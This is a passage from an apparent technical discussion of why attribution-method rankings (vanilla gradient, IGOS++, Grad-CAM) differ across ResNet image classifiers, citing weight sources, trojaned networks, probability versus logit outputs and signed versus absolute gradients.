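An apparent exception for ResNet50 could also come from the network's weights, which can differ between two networks with the same name. Schulz and colleagues took their weights from the torchvision library, Nishankar and colleagues used the timm library, and trojaned networks go through additional training. Gu and colleagues found that the vanilla gradient beats IGOS++ on insertion for the CLIP version of ResNet-101 but loses to it for the version trained on class labels. Those two versions also differ in architecture, because CLIP's replaces the final average pooling with attention. Even so, knowing that a network is a ResNet isn't enough to predict the ranking.

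The choice of output to explain can also matter, because explaining a probability removes any part of the gradient that all the logits share. In its visual examples, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* uses probabilities for gradient methods and logits for Grad-CAM and its relatives. A comparison set up this way partly tests the choice of output. Hesse and colleagues found that using probabilities lowered the scores of almost every method on ResNet-50, so mixing probabilities and logits in a benchmark can change the ranking.

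How signed gradients are converted into a heatmap can affect scores more than the architecture does. In tests by Schulz and colleagues on ResNet50, the saliency version beats the gradient version by 0.10 on the box test and by 0.29 on deletion. Moving from VGG16 to ResNet50 changes the saliency version's scores by only 0.03 and 0.04. The names suggest that the saliency version uses absolute values and the gradient version keeps the signs. If so, a benchmark that uses absolute values for the vanilla gradient and signed values for other fine-grained methods could make the vanilla gradient look like an exception on any network. This may have happened in the test by Casper and colleagues.
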